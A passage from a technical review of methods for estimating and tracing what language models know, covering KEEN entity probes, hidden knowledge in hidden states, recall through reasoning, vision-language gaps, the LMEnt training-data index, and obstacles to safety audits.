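| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
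| Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The outside predictor was better on new trivia questions for five of the six models, but the internal direction carried over better to other subjects. Asking the models to state their own confidence worked poorly on trivia, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.64. The internal direction was close to chance on school maths problems, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60, and the other methods did no better.

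As with KEEN, the ranking transferred better than the cut-off. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the trivia direction ranked medal questions fairly well, scoring 0.77, but with a cut-off also chosen on trivia, it classified only 55% of them correctly. Training on medal questions raised that to 78%.

### The model's own knowledge or the question's difficulty

If an outside predictor can do nearly as well as a probe, the probe may be detecting how hard a question is for models in general rather than what this particular model knows.

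Sharma and colleagues provide some of the evidence for this view. They used embedding models to predict which individual claims in FActScore biographies were supported by the subject's Wikipedia page. The best AUROC ranged from 0.80 for ChatGPT's biographies to 0.90 for those by Alpaca, an early open model. Unlike KEEN, this method assesses each claim separately, but it needs the claim as input, so it works only after the model has written the claim.

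Their comparison with hidden states, on facts from two databases, is less informative than it looks because they used hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B throughout, even when predicting GPT-4o's knowledge. Only the results for Llama compare embeddings with the model's own hidden states. The best embeddings still predicted Llama's knowledge better, with AUROCs of 0.81 against 0.61 on one database and 0.69 against 0.59 on the other.

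In a more careful comparison, *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of a different model given the same question. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, probes using a model's own hidden states did not reliably predict correctness better on the full test sets.

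However, any two of the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions. A probe that detected only whether one model knew the answer would therefore predict both models' correctness well. So the researchers looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness better than the other model's did in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but not in maths. The factual advantage was absent in early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts.

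Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own probe closed only about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. When they added a 32-billion-parameter model, the gain was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC in 11 of 12 factual combinations. Their figures also imply that a model's own probe scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on the questions where models disagreed, and 0.5 is chance. Most of what these probes detect seems to be common to many models.

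Ashuach and colleagues also cut questions down to their names and nouns, and much of the predictive power on factual questions remained. This supports KEEN's premise that a name alone carries much information. But Gottesman and Geva did not compare KEEN with a probe on another model's hidden states, so it is unclear how much of a KEEN score is specific to the model. A signal shared across models may be enough to forecast errors, but it would be much less useful for checking unlearning, where the altered model is supposed to differ from other models on the facts in question.

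### Errors about things the model knows

Even a perfect estimate of a model's knowledge would miss some hallucinations, because a model can get a question wrong even when it has the knowledge to answer it. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then changed the text around them. In one version, the prompt opened with a child asking for help with a school project. The model now answered some of the questions incorrectly.

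The researchers measured the model's certainty in three ways, including the probability it gave to the first token of its answer. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers about known facts were still above the cut-off. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

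KEEN would probably miss these errors. It processes the name in a fixed, neutral prompt, so the score is the same whether or not the actual request mentions a child's school project. A probe that reads the full request could in principle detect the difference.

### Answers that appear only after reasoning

A score taken beforehand can also be too pessimistic. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, including two that reversed the subject and the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25 to 33% of them. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65% of the stored facts that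 they could not recall directly. The passages averaged over 100 words and may have helped models guess some facts, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable ones.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), which Geva co-wrote, examined why reasoning helps models recall simple facts. On 1,000 short factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 20.6% of the time without reasoning and 27.9% with it. When its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, it was right 26.2% of the time, so extra computation helps even without useful content. Recalling related facts also helps. For example, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but got the name right after listing the kings in order.

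A probe trained on direct answers could therefore lead a system to refuse questions that the model would have answered correctly after reasoning. Training the probe on answers given after reasoning might partly correct this, but reasoning also introduces errors. When every checked fact in Gemini's reasoning was true, 41.4% of its final answers were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On a second set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions account for part of the gap, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. A score taken before the model starts reasoning would be the same for all those attempts, so it couldn't distinguish the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

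Checking the reasoning can catch some of these errors. In a simulation, Gekhman and colleagues kept only attempts whose reasoning contained facts that a web search had confirmed. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set of questions and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the second.

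## Auditing what a model knows and where it learned it

An audit would cover many subjects in advance, whereas a system that scores names as requests arrive covers only the subjects users bring up. The auditor would compile a list of entities, run the model once on each name, apply the KEEN probe and group the scores by subject to see where the model's knowledge is strong or weak. Gottesman and Geva propose a similar method for finding gaps that a developer could fill with further training. Using the method to check whether a model knows too much about a sensitive subject is an inference from their results.

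The probe's main attraction is speed. They estimate that questioning the model takes 5.3 to 27 times as long, based on the number of passes through the model. Each entity had about 5.3 questions, and each answer takes one to five passes because the model produces one token per pass. The estimate leaves out the 12,324 questions the model had to answer to provide training data for the probe, but an auditor has to do that only once per model.

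KEEN also suits comparisons between groups, because averaging partly cancels out random errors in individual scores. The averages would still be pulled towards the middle, so the differences between strong and weak areas would look smaller than they are.

### Which words move the score

A standard KEEN score doesn't show what it is based on, because the probe weighs thousands of numbers that have no individual meaning. Gottesman and Geva therefore trained a second version using vocabulary projection. Its input is a rescaled score for each of the 30,000 to 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the probe learns one weight per token. An entity's KEEN score rises if its hidden state favours a token with a positive weight more than other entities' states do, and falls if that token's weight is negative. This version's correlation with QA accuracy was within 0.01 of the original's in all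 six models.

They then kept only the 50 most influential tokens and trained a smaller probe on those. Its correlations were 0.48 to 0.64, compared with 0.58 to 0.68 for the full version. In four of the six models, it did worse than the probe that uses attention outputs.

"Senator" and "Players" were among the tokens that raised the score for Pythia 12B. The table shows some entities for which these tokens scored highly, with each token's rescaled score and the model's accuracy on questions about the entity.

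| Entity | Token | QA accuracy | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand Paul | Senator | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Beau Biden | Senator | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Average entity | Senator | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| AC Milan | Players | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Moneyball | Players | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Aston Villa | Players | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Average entity | Players | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The tokens seem to mark broad themes, politics and sport, since Beau Biden was never a senator and *Moneyball* is a film about baseball. Gottesman and Geva take the high accuracies as a sign that the model's knowledge clusters around such themes, but they list only four entities for each token. To confirm that the model knows a theme well, an auditor would need the accuracy for every entity strongly associated with the token.

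Weak areas are harder to interpret. Many of the tokens that lower the score are fragments or numbers, such as "lys", "VERT" and "16". Gottesman and Geva offer the "possible interpretation" that when a model has little information about an entity, its hidden state favours less meaningful tokens, so these tokens could indicate gaps in its knowledge. They found that such tokens generally rank higher for entities about which the model got every question wrong than for those about which it got every question right. However, a probe trained to predict accuracy would tend to select tokens with that pattern whatever the cause. The fragments might reflect how the model splits up rare names. Some of the tokens that lower the score are also ordinary words, including "circadian", "hurt" and "book". Even if the interpretation is correct, an auditor can't tell from "lys" which subject the model is weak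 on.

### Knowledge that answers miss

An auditor could skip the probe and ask the model the extra questions instead. But a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model lacks the knowledge, even if no one has tried to make it unlearn anything.

In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this prompt, a model must identify the performer as John Lennon and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. The researchers inserted hidden states into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe the entity those states represent. They found that the first step usually happens in the early layers, at the last token of "Imagine". The result then passes to the end of the prompt, where later layers complete the second step. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the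 fact about his spouse.

To test this explanation, they took two-step questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. They recorded a hidden state at a later layer, ran the same prompt again with that state inserted at an earlier layer, and let the model finish. This method, called back-patching, runs the later state through the earlier layers, which can then supply the missing fact. It produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position in the prompt. The highest figure was for Pythia 6.9B, while the largest model, Llama 3 70B, reached 57 to 58%.

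These figures are generous, because a question counted as recovered if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has hundreds of pairs, so some right answers may have been luck. Biran and colleagues say back-patching is not yet a practical way to run a model, and they expect it would work far better to have the model write out its steps. Failing a two-step question is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks either fact. It would be safer for an audit to test the facts separately and let the model reason.

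Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave a formal definition of hidden knowledge. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculate how often a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher:

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

An external method uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal method can also use the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gets a higher average K than every external method, by more than chance would explain.

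One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although BMW makes an engine called the B58. Two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones made eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by how likely Gemma 2 9B was to generate them put three pairs in the right order, so K was 0.375. Ranking them by the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether each answer was true got five pairs right. A linear probe on the hidden states got all eight right.

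The full study used about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. The probe beat all three external methods for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues mention the safety risk that such knowledge could surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information. They cite the KEEN fine-tuning experiment as an earlier hint of hidden knowledge rather than a demonstration.

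The definition requires the internal method to beat every possible external method, and nobody can test them all. Better prompts might bring out some of what the probe detected. Calderon and colleagues argue that knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals may just need the right context. In their tests, frontier models had stored rare facts nearly as often as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. Models were also worse at answering questions when the subject and answer were reversed, but they were just as good at picking the answer from a list.

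*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) introduces another test, which doesn't require access to hidden states. The tester supplies the first token of the right answer, checks whether the model can complete it, and compares the result with those from incorrect first tokens of the same kind. An outside auditor could use this test wherever a company lets users write the start of the model's reply. Unlike KEEN, both this test and the *Inside-Out* probe require the auditor to have the right answer already.

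### Names and pictures

An audit based on names also doesn't show what a model can do with a photograph. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, built PopVQA, a dataset of 15,395 entities with images, mostly of celebrities. They asked each model to name the entity in each picture and kept only the entities it named correctly. Then they compared its answers to questions like "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" with its answers when the question referred to "the subject of this image".

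Accuracy fell for all five models. LLaVA 7B dropped about 18 percentage points, from 45.3% to 27.6%, while Qwen2-VL lost only 4.3 points. LLaVA 7B identified the person in the image only around layer 20 of 32, which left few layers for recalling a fact about them. The models often gave the subject's own name when asked for a spouse or parent, which fits that explanation.

A KEEN score for a name would therefore tend to overestimate how well these models answer questions about a picture of the same person. The score also doesn't measure whether the model recognises the person in the picture. LLaVA 7B correctly named only 925 of the entities, and Qwen2-VL named 3,143. An auditor concerned about privacy would need to test recognition separately.

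### Finding the training text

Probing or questioning a model can show that it knows something, but not where it learned it. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues released *LMEnt* in 2025, ahead of its publication in 2026, to make the sources of a model's knowledge easier to study. It consists of a training corpus, a search index and a set of models trained on the corpus. The corpus is English Wikipedia, with 3.6 billion tokens and about 400 million marked mentions of entities.

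Searching for a name in ordinary text misses many mentions and returns many wrong ones. In the article on the American football player Josh Allen, "Buffalo" sometimes means his team, the Buffalo Bills, and sometimes the city. The team also appears as "the team". LMEnt assigns each mention to an entity's unique Wikidata identifier using three sources:

1. Hyperlinks, which Wikipedia's editors added by hand. "Buffalo Bills" links to the team's page.
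2. Entity linking, in which a model uses the context to choose among possible entities. It matched one "Buffalo" to the city with a confidence of 0.98.
3. Coreference resolution, in which a model groups the words in an article that refer to the same thing. It connected "the team" and another "Buffalo" to the Bills.

The index divides the corpus into 10.5 million passages and records the training step at which a model processed each one. An auditor can therefore look up every step that involved a given entity. The 12 models have 170 million, 600 million or 1 billion parameters and went through the corpus one, two, four or six times. Copies saved during training, called checkpoints, bring the total to about 4,000.

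Gottesman and colleagues compared the LMEnt index with several kinds of text search on 1,000 entities, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge samples of the results. LMEnt found more correct passages for 66.3% to 80.4% of the entities, depending on the search method it was compared with. At least 97% of its results were correct, even when it returned a very large number of passages. That share fell to 27% for a search that matched every known alias regardless of capitalization. The test provides little evidence about pronouns, though, because a single passage often didn't give the judge enough context to identify who "he" was.

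They then used the index to examine which facts the 1-billion-parameter model could recall. The best predictor was the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, which did better than page views, the usual measure of popularity, or mentions of either entity alone. The model answered 66% of questions correctly when the subject and answer often appeared together, compared with 7.4% overall. The same pattern held for three models from other groups. This count can differ between facts about the same person, whereas KEEN gives that person a single score.

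However, frequent mention does not guarantee that a model will learn or retain a fact. The model learned some facts whose entities had appeared together ten times or fewer between two checkpoints, and it lost some whose entities had appeared together over 1,000 times. For common facts, the model answered correctly more often when a higher share of passages named both entities instead of using pronouns or descriptions. These are correlations, and Gottesman and colleagues call for experiments that change the wording to test for a causal effect.

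The index also can't prove that a particular passage taught the model a fact. A passage can mention both France and Paris without saying that Paris is the capital. The index only gives an auditor a list of candidate sources. To show that one of them mattered, the auditor would have to train another model without it, which is practical with models this small.

### Overriding a fact in the prompt

Gottesman and colleagues also tested how easily a prompt can override what a model has learned. They gave the model a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and counted the override as successful if the model continued with "Rome".

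This worked 58% to 78% of the time at an early checkpoint. After roughly one pass through the corpus, facts whose subject and answer often appeared together had become much harder to override. Weakly associated facts stayed easier to override, as did facts the model had switched between getting right and wrong during training.

This procedure, which the paper calls in-context editing, differs from unlearning because it leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can answer "Paris" again once the false statement is removed. The experiments did not test whether strongly associated facts are also harder to unlearn, though that may seem likely. LMEnt would be a good place to test this, because researchers could remove chosen passages, retrain a small model and compare it with one that had unlearned them.

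### What stands in the way of a safety audit

Gottesman and colleagues present LMEnt as a resource for research, such as studying hallucinations and tracing knowledge to its source. The paper does not go as far as using it in safety audits, and such audits face several obstacles.

Tracing where a model learned a fact requires its training data. Developers of leading models rarely share that data or the models' hidden states with outsiders. In practice, developers can audit their own systems this way, but outsiders need an open model or special permission.

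The auditor also has to know which names to test. LMEnt's corpus would supply a list of about 7.3 million entities, but it includes only those with a Wikidata identifier. A private person whose home address appears on a web page probably doesn't have one, so they would be missing from the list.

A more basic problem is that much hazardous knowledge belongs to no single entity. Making a dangerous chemical takes knowledge of quantities, conditions and what to do when a step fails. KEEN would produce a score for the chemical's name, but its probe was trained on questions about things like birthplaces, film directors and football leagues. A high score might only mean that the model can recall encyclopedia facts about the substance. Questions about the procedure itself, like those in the hazardous-biology benchmark from the unlearning studies, are a more direct test.

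LMEnt's models are also very different from the systems that most need auditing. They have at most 1 billion parameters, were trained only on Wikipedia and had no post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Modern training sets often exceed 10 trillion tokens, nearly 3,000 times the size of LMEnt's. Marking the mentions in LMEnt took eight H100 chips five days. At that rate, marking 10 trillion tokens would take 1,000 such chips almost four months. A large company could afford that, but most academic groups could not. Most web text also lacks Wikipedia's hyperlinks, which were the most useful of the three sources.

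Cruder forms of tracing already work at larger scale. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts how often 215 countries and territories appear in the training data of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, adding up the counts for each one's different names. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced facts in post-trained OLMo 2 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On facts about rare entities, a linear probe on the hidden states scored 84%, while the models expressed the facts 54% of the time. The two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not give the amount of hidden knowledge. Ye and colleagues searched for exact names and classed an entity as rare if its name appeared once. LMEnt's results suggest that such a search misses many indirect mentions, so some of these entities may have been less rare than they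 seemed.

Even with full access and a complete index, this kind of audit would cover only what a model can recall and which texts that knowledge could have come from. Two models could have the same knowledge of a chemical from the same passages, yet one might refuse to help a user make it while the other gave instructions. Their KEEN scores could still be identical, because the probe doesn't measure a model's goals or its reasons for giving a particular answer.
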